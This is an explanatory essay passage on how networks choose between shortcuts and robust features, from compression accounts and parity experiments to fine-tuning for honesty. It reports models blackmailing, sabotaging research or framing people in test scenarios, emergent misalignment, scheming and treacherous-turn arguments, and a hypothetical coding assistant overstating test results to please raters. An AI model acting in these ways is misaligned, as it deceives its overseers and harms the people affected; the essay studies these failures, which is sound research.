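Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied a related approach to language models in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*. They used a small model to find training examples whose loss fell slowly, then repeated or varied those examples when fine-tuning larger models. Accuracy on mathematical reasoning rose by up to 18% in relative terms. They attribute the gain to weaker simplicity bias, which they demonstrated in a simplified transformer. The higher accuracy does not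 by itself show that the larger models had stopped using a shortcut.

The number of bits needed to describe a model depends on the code, and Marty and colleagues use a code based on how the network learns. They shuffle every feature except one, so that only that feature predicts the label, and train networks on growing amounts of this data. L is the total extra loss on new examples, in bits, until the network has learned the feature. By this measure, a feature is simple if the network learns it from few examples.

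This connects the account to the number of bits needed to specify a feature's form. Naming the three switches that control the bulb takes about 27 bits. But a learner that performs at chance until it has seen a million examples has a loss of about one bit on each of them, so the parity takes about a million bits in this code.

### A lower and an upper limit on the data

Marty and colleagues call the case described so far scenario A: the robust feature is more complex than the shortcut but predicts the labels better. In this scenario, the crossover is the minimum amount of data needed for the network to rely on the robust feature instead of the shortcut.

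In scenario B, the robust feature is the simpler option, but a more complex model predicts the training labels even better. Training data often come from several environments, such as different hospitals or websites, in which the same feature can have different meanings. A model that identifies each example's environment can use those differences. It needs a longer description, and it may fail in an environment that was not in the training data. With enough data, the total saving from encoding the labels more compactly exceeds the extra description length, so there is also a maximum amount of data beyond which the robust model no longer gives the shortest message.

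The table combines both scenarios, using invented figures. The last three columns give the total number of bits for datasets of different sizes.

| Model | Description (bits) | Excess bits per example | 100,000 examples | 500,000 examples | 2,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 1,000 | 0.15 | 16,000 | 76,000 | 301,000 |
| Robust | 11,000 | 0.10 | 21,000 | 61,000 | 211,000 |
| Uses environment cues | 101,000 | 0 | 101,000 | 101,000 | 101,000 |

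The robust model has the shortest total between 200,000 and 900,000 examples. But if the model with environment cues took only 26,000 bits to describe, it would overtake the robust model at 150,000 examples, before the robust model overtook the shortcut at 200,000. The robust model would then not have the shortest total at any dataset size.

So more data of the same kind can move a model away from the robust feature. Suppose the people who rate a coding assistant approve overstated test reports in a few projects and insist on accurate ones everywhere else. With a modest dataset, a rule of always reporting accurately might still give the shortest description, even though it mispredicts the ratings in those few projects. With a much larger dataset from the same raters, a shorter description comes from a rule of overstating results only in the lenient projects, identified by their file names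 and writing style.

This upper limit exists only if the robust feature makes predictable mistakes on the training labels. If accurate reporting matched every rating, no other cue could save more bits, and extra data could not favour a more complex rule. Correcting the ratings in the lenient projects would therefore help more than collecting more ratings.

### The coloured-digit experiments

Marty and colleagues tested the account on images of handwritten digits, which a network had to classify as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). Each image contained up to three clues: the digit's shape, its colour, and a watermark in the last column of pixels. The images came from two environments, one where green went with low digits and one where it went with high digits.

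In scenario A, three quarters of the images came from one environment, so colour gave the right label 75% of the time. Shape was always right but harder to learn. In scenario B, the two environments were equally common, so colour alone was useless. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels at random, which limited shape to 85% accuracy. The watermark identified the environment, and together with colour it determined every label, including the flipped ones. To use the watermark, a network had to memorise 100 patterns, 50 for each environment.

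They trained small networks, with two hidden layers of 256 units, on datasets of many sizes. To see which clue a network relied on, they shuffled one clue at a time across the test images and measured how far accuracy fell. In scenario A, networks trained on little data relied on colour, and those trained on more relied on shape. In scenario B, reliance on shape peaked at intermediate dataset sizes, and networks trained on more data relied on the watermark instead, which made them less robust.

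The networks switched features at close to the dataset sizes that the description lengths predicted. The correlation between predicted and observed sizes was 0.976 across all the settings tried. Making colour less reliable led networks to abandon it sooner, and adding more watermark patterns delayed the move away from shape. However, the networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden change. Marty and colleagues suggest that near the crossover a network can use part of both features. Their calculation does not allow this because each candidate model uses a separate set of features.

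### Whether networks compress as the theory assumes

The theory treats a network as an ideal compressor, which always finds the model with the shortest total description. Other experiments give reasons to doubt this. Hermann and colleagues changed which feature their networks relied on by multiplying a feature by 64 and, separately, by adding layers. The multiplication adds at most a few bits to the shortest description of a model that uses the feature. Pezeshki and colleagues changed the outcome by altering the penalty in the loss. An ideal compressor with a fixed code would give the same answer in all these cases.

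The account is compatible with such results because Marty and colleagues let L depend on the learner, so L can change with the input scale, the penalty or the architecture. Some architectures, for example, learn parities from noisy labels much more readily than others. But letting L depend on the learner makes the claim more modest. The digit experiments support the claim that how fast a network learns each feature separately predicts which one it will use when both are present. They do not establish that the network finds the shortest possible description.

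The compression account may also allow for the networks that kept the 95% feature, though they look like a clearer counterexample because Shah and colleagues had enough data for them to learn the better features alone. The simple feature carried no information on a tenth of the examples, so switching would have saved only 0.1 bits per example. If a network needs n examples to learn a seven-band feature and loses up to one bit on each until then, L is at most about n bits, and the crossover could be as high as 10n examples. A network can therefore need ten times as much data to learn a feature in place of a good shortcut as to learn it alone.

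Memorisation is a more serious difference. In a compressed message, memorising an exception saves no bits, because the model's description has to include the memorised label, so exceptions keep counting against the shortcut. In gradient descent, a memorised example has almost no loss, so it stops pushing the weights towards the better feature. A network that memorises easily could therefore keep a shortcut well past the predicted crossover.

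The direct evidence for the crossover formula comes from one family of simple images and one small type of network, because estimating L requires training many networks from scratch. Applying the formula to honesty would also require training data in which honesty predicts the label and every shortcut has been shuffled, but researchers can shuffle only the shortcuts they have identified.

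## Whether structured data and earlier training remove the cost

The estimate of a million examples for three switches comes from an unusually hard setting, in which the inputs are random bits and the network starts from random weights. Text and photographs have much more structure, and a language model has usually learned thousands of features before it starts learning a new one. Either of these differences might remove the need for so many examples. Researchers have tested both possibilities, mostly on artificial data whose structure they can control.

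### A grammar full of synonyms

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduces a task called the Random Hierarchy Model. It imitates the way a picture contains a face, which contains eyes and a mouth, which consist of edges. To make an example, the computer picks a class and replaces it with a group of s symbols. It then replaces each symbol with a group of s lower-level symbols, and continues for L levels. The network receives only the lowest-level symbols and must predict the class.

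Every class and symbol has m possible replacements, which work like synonyms. The researchers choose the rules at random, except that no group can stand for two symbols, so each bottom row belongs to exactly one class.

Suppose there are 8 classes, 8 symbols per level, 8 synonyms for each symbol, groups of two, and three levels. The bottom row then has 2³ = 8 symbols. Each example requires 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 choices of synonym, so there are 8 × 8⁷ = 16,777,216 different examples.

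Synonyms have the same correlation with the class. Suppose the pairs "ab" and "gf" both stand for the symbol D. The class affects the pair only through D, so if 16% of the examples with D in first position belong to class 3, then so do 16% of those that start with "ab" and 16% of those that start with "gf". A network can therefore find synonyms from how often each pair occurs with each class, before it has learned the upper levels. Treating synonyms as one symbol halves the row, and the network can then repeat the process at the next level.

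The number of examples this takes depends on when the correlations stand out from sampling noise.

- **Signal:** Three choices, one per level, lead from a class to the pair in a given position. That makes 8³ = 512 routes to 64 possible pairs, or 8 routes per pair on average. Since the rules are random, the number varies between pairs by about √8, which is 35% of the average.
- **Noise:** With 8 classes and 64 pairs, about P/512 of P examples have a given class and a given pair in that position. Random sampling changes this count by about √(P/512).

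The two are the same relative size when P/512 = 8, so P = 4,096. The general formula is

number of examples ≈ (number of classes) × m^L.

This argument relies on the assumptions that the routes are independent and that m is large, but its formula still predicted the experimental results well when Cagnetta and colleagues recorded how many examples deep networks needed to bring their error below a tenth of the chance level. In the small case, 4,096 examples are 0.024% of all possible examples. After the network has merged the lowest synonyms, the rest of the task has two levels and needs only 8 × 8² = 512 examples, so the lowest level determines how many examples the whole task needs.

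Networks with a single hidden layer needed much more data. In experiments with two levels, they needed a substantial share of all possible examples, and that total grows exponentially with the length of the row. If our small case had four levels, a deep network would need about 33,000 examples out of a possible 8¹⁶, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴. Deep networks lost their advantage when the researchers trained them in a way that left their internal features almost unchanged.

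The hierarchy alone is not enough to let networks learn the task from little data. Cagnetta and colleagues built another version in which every group of symbols was equally common in every class, at every level. Deep networks of the right shape stayed close to chance on it, in some cases even with more than 90% of all possible examples. With two classes, two symbols and two synonyms, this version is a parity function. Networks therefore need less data in the original version because the random choice of rules creates correlations between small parts of the input and the class.

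Photographs may have such correlations. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Cagnetta and colleagues guess three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms. The formula then gives 1,250 to 33,750 examples, roughly what modern networks need. But nobody has measured the number of levels or synonyms in photographs, and one more level would multiply the estimate by 5 to 15.

### How far back a language model can look

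The same comparison of signal and noise can be made on real text, where the correlations are measurable. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, used it to predict how fast a language model's loss falls as its training data grow. They measured two properties of the text:

- The correlation between two tokens that are n places apart falls roughly as n^(−β).
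- The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n tokens, falls towards its limit roughly as n^(−γ).

In a sample of P tokens, noise hides correlations smaller than about 1/√P. Correlations between tokens n places apart shrink as n^(−β), so a model needs about n^(2β) tokens of data before it can start to use tokens n places back. In TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, β is 0.88, so looking twice as far back takes about 3.4 times as much data, and looking ten times as far back takes about 58 times as much.

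Solving for n gives the distance a model can use, which grows as P^(1/(2β)). Putting this distance into the second law gives

excess loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2β)).

With γ = 0.325, the predicted exponent for TinyStories is 0.185, so ten times as much data would lower the excess loss by about 35%. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. Both predictions matched the curves of small transformers trained from scratch, although neither was fitted to those curves.

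The match is impressive, but the researchers estimated γ from the losses of their best-trained models rather than from the text alone, because counting every long context is infeasible. Several architectures gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. The derivation also assumes that a model quickly learns to use nearby tokens once they are in range, and the researchers found support for this at distances of up to 12 tokens. Their largest datasets allowed models to use only a few tens of tokens, so the theory is untested for models that train on trillions of tokens and read documents of 100,000 tokens or more.

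In natural language, the amount of data needed to learn a typical dependency seems to grow as a modest power of its distance, and is far less than a parity requires. But the theory predicts average loss, and a model could fail to learn a feature that helps with one token in a million without visibly changing the loss curve.

### Weak features stay expensive

Structure also doesn't remove the need for extra data to learn weak features. *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* (Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026) studies targets that are sums of many features, each depending on its own hidden direction in d random inputs. "Hierarchical" here means that the features are ranked by strength, not that some are built from others.

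If the strengths fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the i-th feature becomes detectable at about i² × d examples. With d = 1,000, and ignoring constants, that is

- 1,000 examples for the first feature;
- 100,000 for the tenth;
- 10,000,000 for the hundredth.

The earlier example x₁ + 0.01x₂ follows the same rule. The new result is that no method can reduce the overall error at a faster rate, and that a simple algorithm closely related to gradient descent achieves this rate. Unlike a parity, a weak feature takes many examples to learn because each one contains little information about it, so a better algorithm would not improve the rate.

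The proof assumes that the inputs are Gaussian and that each feature correlates with a polynomial of degree two, so it doesn't cover features that are both weak and parity-like.

### Learning the parts first

Training on other tasks can provide an intermediate step that the target task lacks. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) gave networks 64 random bits and five tasks. Each of the four basic tasks was to compute the parity of a separate group of four bits. The fifth, composite task was to compute the parity of all 16 of those bits. Extra input bits showed which task applied.

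When the training data contained all five tasks in equal amounts, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task within two billion examples. Most of those 27 networks needed at most 200 million examples, a fifth of which (40 million) were of the composite task. When the data contained only the composite task, none of 40 networks learned it within two billion examples.

The likely reason is that the first hidden layer learned the four small parities and the second combined them. There are 635,376 ways to choose four bits out of 64, but about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose 16. Networks with only one hidden layer learned more slowly, as this explanation predicts. But 19 of them still learned the composite task from the mixed data, so the basic tasks must also help in some other way.

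This is the strongest experimental evidence that a skill can be impractical to learn on its own but practical to learn as part of broader training. Michaud and colleagues warn that the task is contrived and that they do not know how strong the effect is in real tasks. They note that people train self-driving cars without first training them on a lot of text.

Having the prerequisite somewhere in the data may not be enough. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, extend the quantization model by letting a skill's difficulty depend on what the network has already learned:

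time to learn a skill ∝ difficulty given current skills ÷ share of examples that need it.

Suppose a skill has difficulty 100 if the network learns it directly and 10 if it already has a certain prerequisite, which itself has difficulty 10. If each is needed in 1% of examples, learning the prerequisite first and then the skill takes 10/0.01 + 10/0.01 = 2,000 units of time, while learning the skill directly takes 10,000. But if the prerequisite is needed in only 0.05% of examples, learning the prerequisite alone takes 20,000 units, so the network will learn the skill directly before it learns the prerequisite.

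Minniti and colleagues saw this reversal in a small experiment with parities. Networks learned the simpler tasks first when the complex tasks built on them were about equally common, but learned most of the complex tasks first, without the intended prerequisites, when those were five times as common. The networks could learn the complex tasks directly because these parities were small. With 16 bits, as in the experiment of Michaud and colleagues, a network that had not learned the prerequisite might learn nothing.

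### Writing out the steps

A model can also get its stepping stones from *chain of thought*, the intermediate steps it writes before its answer. To find the parity of three switches, it could first write x₁x₂ and then multiply it by x₃. If training checks both steps, the model has to find only two inputs for each step, instead of three at once. Under Abbe and colleagues' conjecture, finding two out of 1,000 switches would take about a thousand examples, while finding three at once would take about a million.

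*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* breaks a long parity into products of two numbers. For eight bits, the transformer multiplies the bits in pairs, then multiplies the results in pairs until one number remains, which takes seven products. When training supplies the correct result of every step, the transformer learns the task in a single gradient update. It can also learn in a few updates without those results in its input, if it uses extra data to check its own intermediate steps.

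The result is a little less striking than it sounds. The transformer has a fixed component that turns the average of two bits into their product, so training only has to find which positions to combine. The loss also covers every intermediate step, even when the model has to generate the steps itself.

*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that, through staged training, a transformer can learn to do the steps inside its layers and stop writing them out. For a parity of 512 bits out of 1,000, this would take nine stages, each using somewhat more than 1,000² examples, up to constants.

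The written steps help even more when some labels are wrong. In that case, researchers believe that no efficient method can learn long parities from the answers alone. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) gives a method that learns them from the written steps, even if the steps also contain errors.

In each of these proofs, somebody who knows the hidden bits writes the steps. Without those steps, one option is to reward the model only for a correct final answer. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) considers a chain of parities in which each link depends on the previous one. A model that guesses 20 links gets them all right about once in a million attempts, so it almost never receives a reward. Training works if the model sees part of the solution first and completes the rest, but this still requires a worked solution.

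*Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) trains a model to develop its own intermediate tokens, without anyone specifying their contents. But the training still provides the steps through easier tasks. The model first learns the parity of a few bits, and each later phase adds one more bit. This method did substantially better than a similar curriculum without the tokens.

It is unclear how far this extends beyond parities. According to *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026), it is still partly a conjecture that a broad class of functions needs intermediate steps for efficient learning. Ordinary text contains many worked solutions, for example in textbooks and forum answers, so pretraining may already have supplied the steps for skills that people explain to each other.

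### Repeating examples

How a network is trained can matter as much as the data. Developers train language models on most pretraining examples only once, because they generally expect new examples to help more than repeated ones. Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, found tasks where repeated examples help more.

In one experiment, transformers had to multiply two whole numbers of up to a million and give the remainder after division by 67. Every model trained on 600 million examples, counting repeats, but the number of distinct examples varied.

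| Distinct examples | Average repetitions | Average accuracy | Models that fully learned the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 60 | 4.4% | 0 of 5 |
| 25 million | 24 | 40.4% | 6 of 25 |
| 50 million | 12 | 59.5% | 7 of 25 |
| 100 million | 6 | 5.4% | 0 of 30 |
| 600 million | 1 | 3.0% | 0 of 30 |

The models memorised the examples when there were too few distinct ones, and learned nothing in the time available when there were too many. None of the models that saw fresh examples learned the task, even after two billion examples.

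Repeating only some of the examples also worked. Models that saw 25 million examples 18 times each, and another 150 million once, reached 92% accuracy. The repeated examples were chosen at random, and choosing them more carefully brought no benefit. So a feature can look unlearnable in a single pass over the data and become learnable when a small part of that data is repeated. Charton and Kempe showed this only for small models on mathematical tasks, including greatest common divisors and the eigenvalues of matrices, and they do not know why it happens.

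### Transformers and simpler networks

Paren found a similar effect with parities that depended on half the bits in a string, and compared transformers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks of fully connected layers. With 10,000 training steps, MLPs reliably learned parities on strings of up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples and up to 22 bits from 80,000. Transformers did best with 8,000 examples, also reaching 16 bits. When every example was new, transformers failed on strings longer than 10 bits.

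The transformers struggled partly because they were trained for too few steps. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data, the longest strings the transformers could learn grew from 14 bits with 2,400 examples to 20 bits with 240,000. They still learned more slowly from larger datasets. On 22 bits, accuracy on the training data was 90% with 24,000 examples and 77% with 240,000, despite ten times as many steps. But accuracy on new strings was higher with the larger dataset, at 70% against 60%.

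Transformers performed better than MLPs with wrong labels but worse on long parities. Paren attributes both results to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers, which makes them less likely to memorise errors but also makes complex features harder for them to find.

In one experiment, networks could use five short parities as shortcuts, each giving the right label 60% of the time, or a longer parity that was always right. With 8,000 examples, both MLPs and transformers fitted the training data almost perfectly but usually failed to use the longer parity when it involved strings of 10 bits or more. With fresh examples in every batch, the MLPs did better, but the transformers often did worse.

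The outcome was better in a simpler experiment with only two competing parities. Given at least 80,000 examples, both kinds of network came to rely on the better parity in every case, although the transformers needed more training steps as the data grew. The comparison is limited because the transformers had about 35 times as many weights and used different training settings, but it does show that results for one architecture can be a poor guide to another.

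Images give a clearer case of architecture determining what a network learns. A slightly stretched picture of a dog still shows a dog. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (Petrini, 2023) reports that convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter all over an image, learn to ignore such distortions, while fully connected networks become worse at ignoring them during training.

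### Optimisers and rare classes

The number of exposures needed to learn a feature depends partly on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights, although the second account treats that number as a property of the feature alone. In ordinary gradient descent, a word that makes up one in 10,000 tokens contributes only about a ten-thousandth of the average gradient, so the weights specific to that word change very slowly.

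*Sign descent* moves every weight by the same amount, using only the sign of each gradient to set the direction. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) proves, for a simple dataset, that gradient descent is slow on rare classes while the speed of sign descent doesn't depend on how common a class is. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, also rescales the step for each weight. It consistently outperformed stochastic gradient descent when a few classes were common and many were rare, as with words in text.

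Newer optimisers may learn rare classes better than Adam does. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) studies Muon, which evens out the size of an update across the directions in a weight matrix. On data with many rare classes, Muon learned those classes more effectively than Adam. The paper also proves that, in a simplified one-layer model, Muon learns common and rare classes about equally well, while Adam can leave large differences between them.

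Rare features are harder to learn partly because of the training method, and developers can reduce that part of the difficulty. An optimiser can make better use of the examples of a feature in the data, but it cannot supply missing ones.

### Features without a stepping stone

Structured data and earlier training reduce the amount of data a network needs to learn a feature when some simpler part of that feature already predicts something. The evidence suggests that they don't reduce it when there is no such part. Deep networks failed on the hierarchical grammar once its correlations were gone, and none of 40 networks learned the 16-bit parity by itself. Earlier training on many other things does not obviously help, because the features a network already has must be parts of the new one to be useful for learning it.

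The last digit of a credit card number is a checksum that depends on all the other digits, so anyone missing even one of them can only guess it. The rule would therefore be very hard for gradient descent to find from card numbers alone. But many web pages explain the rule, and a language model that has learned from them could work out the digit step by step. The amount of data needed to learn this feature depends on whether the training data include the explanation as well as the numbers.

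There are reasons to expect that few useful features are like card numbers without the explanation. Damian and colleagues found that targets that need many more than d examples are fragile exceptions. Networks also learn a very wide range of things from text and images, which would be surprising if parity-like features were very common.

That second reason is weaker than it looks, because the successes of trained networks are evidence mainly about the features they learned. A useful feature that no network has learned would leave a little unexplained loss, which looks the same as randomness in the data.

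Nobody can yet list the natural features that lack a stepping stone. For each feature, researchers would need labelled data and would have to show that no simpler function predicts the label, including any function of the features that a pretrained model already has. There are far too many candidates to check. The theory based on language statistics covers only correlations between pairs of tokens, so it would miss a feature that shows up only in combinations of three or more.

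Learning a simpler feature first can help a network learn a harder one, but it can also halt learning if the simpler feature leaves too little error. In the target x₁ + x₁x₂x₃, learning x₁ removes half of the squared error, and the other half still trains the network to use x₂ and x₃. A coding assistant that relies on "the report passes a check" has almost no error left to train it to use "the report matches the test results".

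## The case that safety-relevant properties are cheap to learn

During pretraining, a language model processes a vast amount of text about lies, promises, fraud and apologies. On the optimistic view, this teaches the model what honesty is, so later training only has to make its behaviour depend on that concept. A few thousand examples might be enough for that.

### Learning a feature and eliciting it

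*Elicitation* is training that makes a model's behaviour depend on a feature it already represents. It can take far fewer examples than learning the feature. Gradient descent may need about a million examples to find the light bulb's three switches from scratch. But if a hidden unit already computes their parity and only its output weight is zero, the unit's activation correlates perfectly with the label, so a few dozen examples are enough to show that the weight should grow.

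Having many features to choose from adds little to the cost. Suppose pretraining has given a model a million features, one of which is "the report matches the test results". The general bound for a finite list of candidates, with both allowances at 0.01, gives

ln(1,000,000 ÷ 0.01) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 1,842 examples.

A list ten times as long would add only about 230 examples. But the bound allows the chosen feature to be wrong in one case in a hundred, and the shortcut "the report passes a check" is wrong in only one in two hundred. Excluding the shortcut requires an ε just below 0.005, which raises the number of examples needed to about 3,700.

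This calculation assumes that the right feature is on the list, the labels are correct and the learner compares every candidate. Gradient descent may select whichever feature is easiest to use, such as the red arrows in the chess book. The optimistic case therefore requires a reason to expect that pretraining produces the right feature and fine-tuning will select it.

### Human values as a natural concept

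John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, offered such a reason in 2020. He began by observing that a simulation of every molecule in a forest contains all there is to know about trees, yet no simple part of it stands for "tree". But neural networks trained on images often have a single unit or direction that responds to trees, across many architectures and datasets.

Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a *natural abstraction*, a summary of the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it. The exact position of each molecule in a tree has no predictable effect on distant things, so a predictor with limited capacity does better if it discards those details and keeps the summary. Different predictors should therefore arrive at similar summaries.

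He argued that human values are probably a summary of this kind, because they help to predict what people do and write. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple representation of human values. He later said he was more confident about the things people value than about values themselves. The claim is easier to accept for a narrower concept such as honesty. A model predicts the next line of a detective novel better if it keeps track of which characters are lying.

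The rest of the argument concerns fine-tuning, in which developers train models on human ratings, an imperfect record of what people want. If a model already represents human values, it can predict most of the ratings from that representation and may never learn the raters' particular mistakes. Wentworth pointed out that this works only if the ratings are good enough to pick out the right concept but too noisy for the model to learn how the raters produce them. The calculation by Marty and colleagues similarly requires neither too little data nor too much, and either condition may be impossible to meet. Wentworth put the chance that this approach succeeds at only 10–20%, even for a model with a simple representation of human values.

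Critics replied that a good predictor of text will also represent what people say they value and what a rater is likely to approve. These concepts fit the ratings better than the raters' actual values do, so training might select one of them instead. How much this matters depends on how often the ratings are wrong. If the ratings were perfect, all of these concepts would fit them equally well, and the data could not be used to tell them apart.

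### Whether training would produce a sudden turn

A separate worry is that a model might behave well throughout training and turn against its developers later. Joe Carlsmith, who studies risks from AI, discussed a counting argument for expecting this. According to the argument, there are more ways for a model to be a schemer than not to be one, because good behaviour in training would help a scheming model achieve almost any hidden goal, whereas a model that isn't scheming must have goals close to the intended ones.

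Belrose and Pope (2024) reject this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. The same kind of count would predict that large networks always fail on new data, because far more functions fit only the training examples than fit both those and new data. Yet trained networks often generalise well, so the number of possible solutions is a poor guide to which one training finds. One reply is that researchers had to develop techniques against overfitting after seeing it happen, and they have no similar experience with scheming.

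Belrose and Pope also argue that training disfavours a *treacherous turn*, in which a model switches from good behaviour to bad once it is in use. AISafety.info, a group that writes introductions to AI safety, summarises their argument. Many kinds of network are biased towards low-frequency functions, whose output changes slowly as the input changes. In Barron's terms, these functions are made mostly of long waves. A treacherous turn is an abrupt change and so a high-frequency function, and no training example rewards it. In compression terms, describing the switch takes extra bits and saves none on the training labels.

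However, it is hard to say what "frequency" means for behaviour. Adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, and language models handle that abrupt change well. A commenter on the AISafety.info page calls the argument too vague for this sort of reason, but adds that claims about the simplicity of dangerous goals are about as vague.

A model might also switch abruptly from good to bad behaviour without having a separate rule for switching. An agent that always does whatever best serves some goal could behave well while people are watching and badly when they are not, so a single short rule would produce both behaviours. Whether training would favour that rule depends on how the model represents its situation, which the frequency argument does not cover.

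The argument also doesn't cover shortcuts. A coding assistant that writes reports to pass a check follows the same rule throughout, so it could be dishonest even if Belrose and Pope are right about scheming.

### Small fine-tuning sets

LIMA, an experiment from 2023, is the best-known early evidence that fine-tuning can work with little data. Researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, and it became a capable general assistant. They proposed that a model learns almost all of its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which style to use when it talks to people.

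That proposal supports the optimistic view of elicitation, but if 1,000 examples mainly teach style, a model could learn to sound candid without its answers depending on the truth. LIMA tested the general quality of the answers, which is weak evidence about honesty when lying would be advantageous.

Newer work tests harder cases. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report on safety training at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. It did so in 22% of cases on average. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on different datasets:

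| Fine-tuning data | Size | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The model declines similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with responses that reason about ethics | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| The model advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The first dataset contained about 10,000 transcripts that all showed the right behaviour in a situation much like the test, but it barely helped. The last dataset was about a tenth of the size and much less like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. It contained only about 1,000 conversations, if they were as long on average as the first dataset's transcripts.

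These results fit the elicitation account well. A transcript in which the model ignores a chance to blackmail someone is consistent with many features, including "stick to the assigned task". A response that explains why blackmail would be wrong is consistent with fewer. The quality of the explanations also mattered a lot. Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing the character the company wants Claude to have. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, almost as high as before training.

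So an estimate of "a few thousand examples" can be right or badly wrong, depending on what the examples contain. A model can also learn to score low on a test of misbehavior from little data without learning the property the test is meant to measure. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model, reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios resembling the test. According to Kutasov and colleagues, it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training used the newer methods.

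One set of scenarios also doesn't cover all the ways a model can go wrong. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further kinds of failure in leading models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Owain Evans, who researches how models generalise, takes a middle position in an interview that Qureshi summarises. He counts the helpfulness of current chatbots as a success for existing methods, but considers those methods far too unreliable for more capable systems. In one of his examples, Claude gave a lower probability that the AI investment bubble would burst if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not if the user mentioned Google or OpenAI.

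### Narrow training with broad effects

If fine-tuning selects features that already exist, training on a narrow task should sometimes change behaviour far outside it. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them, and the models began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. This is called *emergent misalignment*. It largely disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for flawed code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. The code was much the same, so the models were responding to what it implied about the assistant writing it.

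Flawed code contains almost no information about how to give bad medical advice or why an AI might want power, so the models must have learned this earlier. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) located internal features that represent characters, or *personas*. One of them, a "toxic persona", was especially effective at controlling the bad behaviour. The study also found emergent misalignment after training on other kinds of incorrect answers, after reinforcement learning (training by reward), and in models without safety training.

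In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced such features back to ordinary text. They found that fine-tuning four open models strengthened internal features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Artificially strengthening single features made well-behaved models misbehave in up to 62% of answers, and adjusting them in misaligned models reduced misbehaviour almost to normal levels. Of a million web documents from a pretraining collection, those that activated the features most were often stories about villains and domination.

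A second line of evidence comes from interfering with fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) removed the relevant directions from a model's activity during fine-tuning, and the broad misbehaviour did not return even on a second pass through the data. In earlier work by other researchers, a milder penalty had stopped preventing the misbehaviour by the second pass.

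Training a model only on examples of bad code can make it harmful in general. *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, a follow-up to Betley and colleagues' work, found that training reaches this broad solution more easily than the narrow one. The compression account suggests that this is because "be harmful" takes few bits to describe if the model already has a feature for it, whereas "be harmful in code and nowhere else" also needs a rule that limits the harm to code.

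In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rate schedule to look for narrow solutions, meaning models that fit the training data equally well but behave better elsewhere. They found no convincing case. They could also use a model's internal activity on questions before the narrow fine-tuning to predict which ones it would answer badly afterwards. This suggests that much of the outcome was determined before fine-tuning, although a limited search can't rule out a narrow solution.

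Optimists see emergent misalignment as evidence for their side. If a small amount of bad data can select a bad character, a small amount of good data should be able to select a good one. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They used otherwise standard reinforcement learning, but included a small share of conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. A comparison model started from the same point and was trained with the same amount of compute.

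The model trained on the traits scored better on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception and of cheating on tasks. Training on health conversations alone improved behaviour in other fields. Answers about health, graded against physicians' criteria, improved even when the training included no health or science conversations.

This is some of the strongest support for the optimistic case, because the data were realistic and the improvement extended to fields the training left out. However, Jagadeesh and colleagues do not give the number of examples, so we can't tell how much data the traits took to learn. A better score on a deception benchmark also shows only that a model deceives less often, not that it is honest in all conditions.

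The size of emergent misalignment may depend on details that have little to do with character. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. It also found only limited evidence of a stable signature in the models' internals. If a model's character changes with such details, selecting the right character is less dependable than the persona account suggests.

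### Pretraining on text about well-behaved AI

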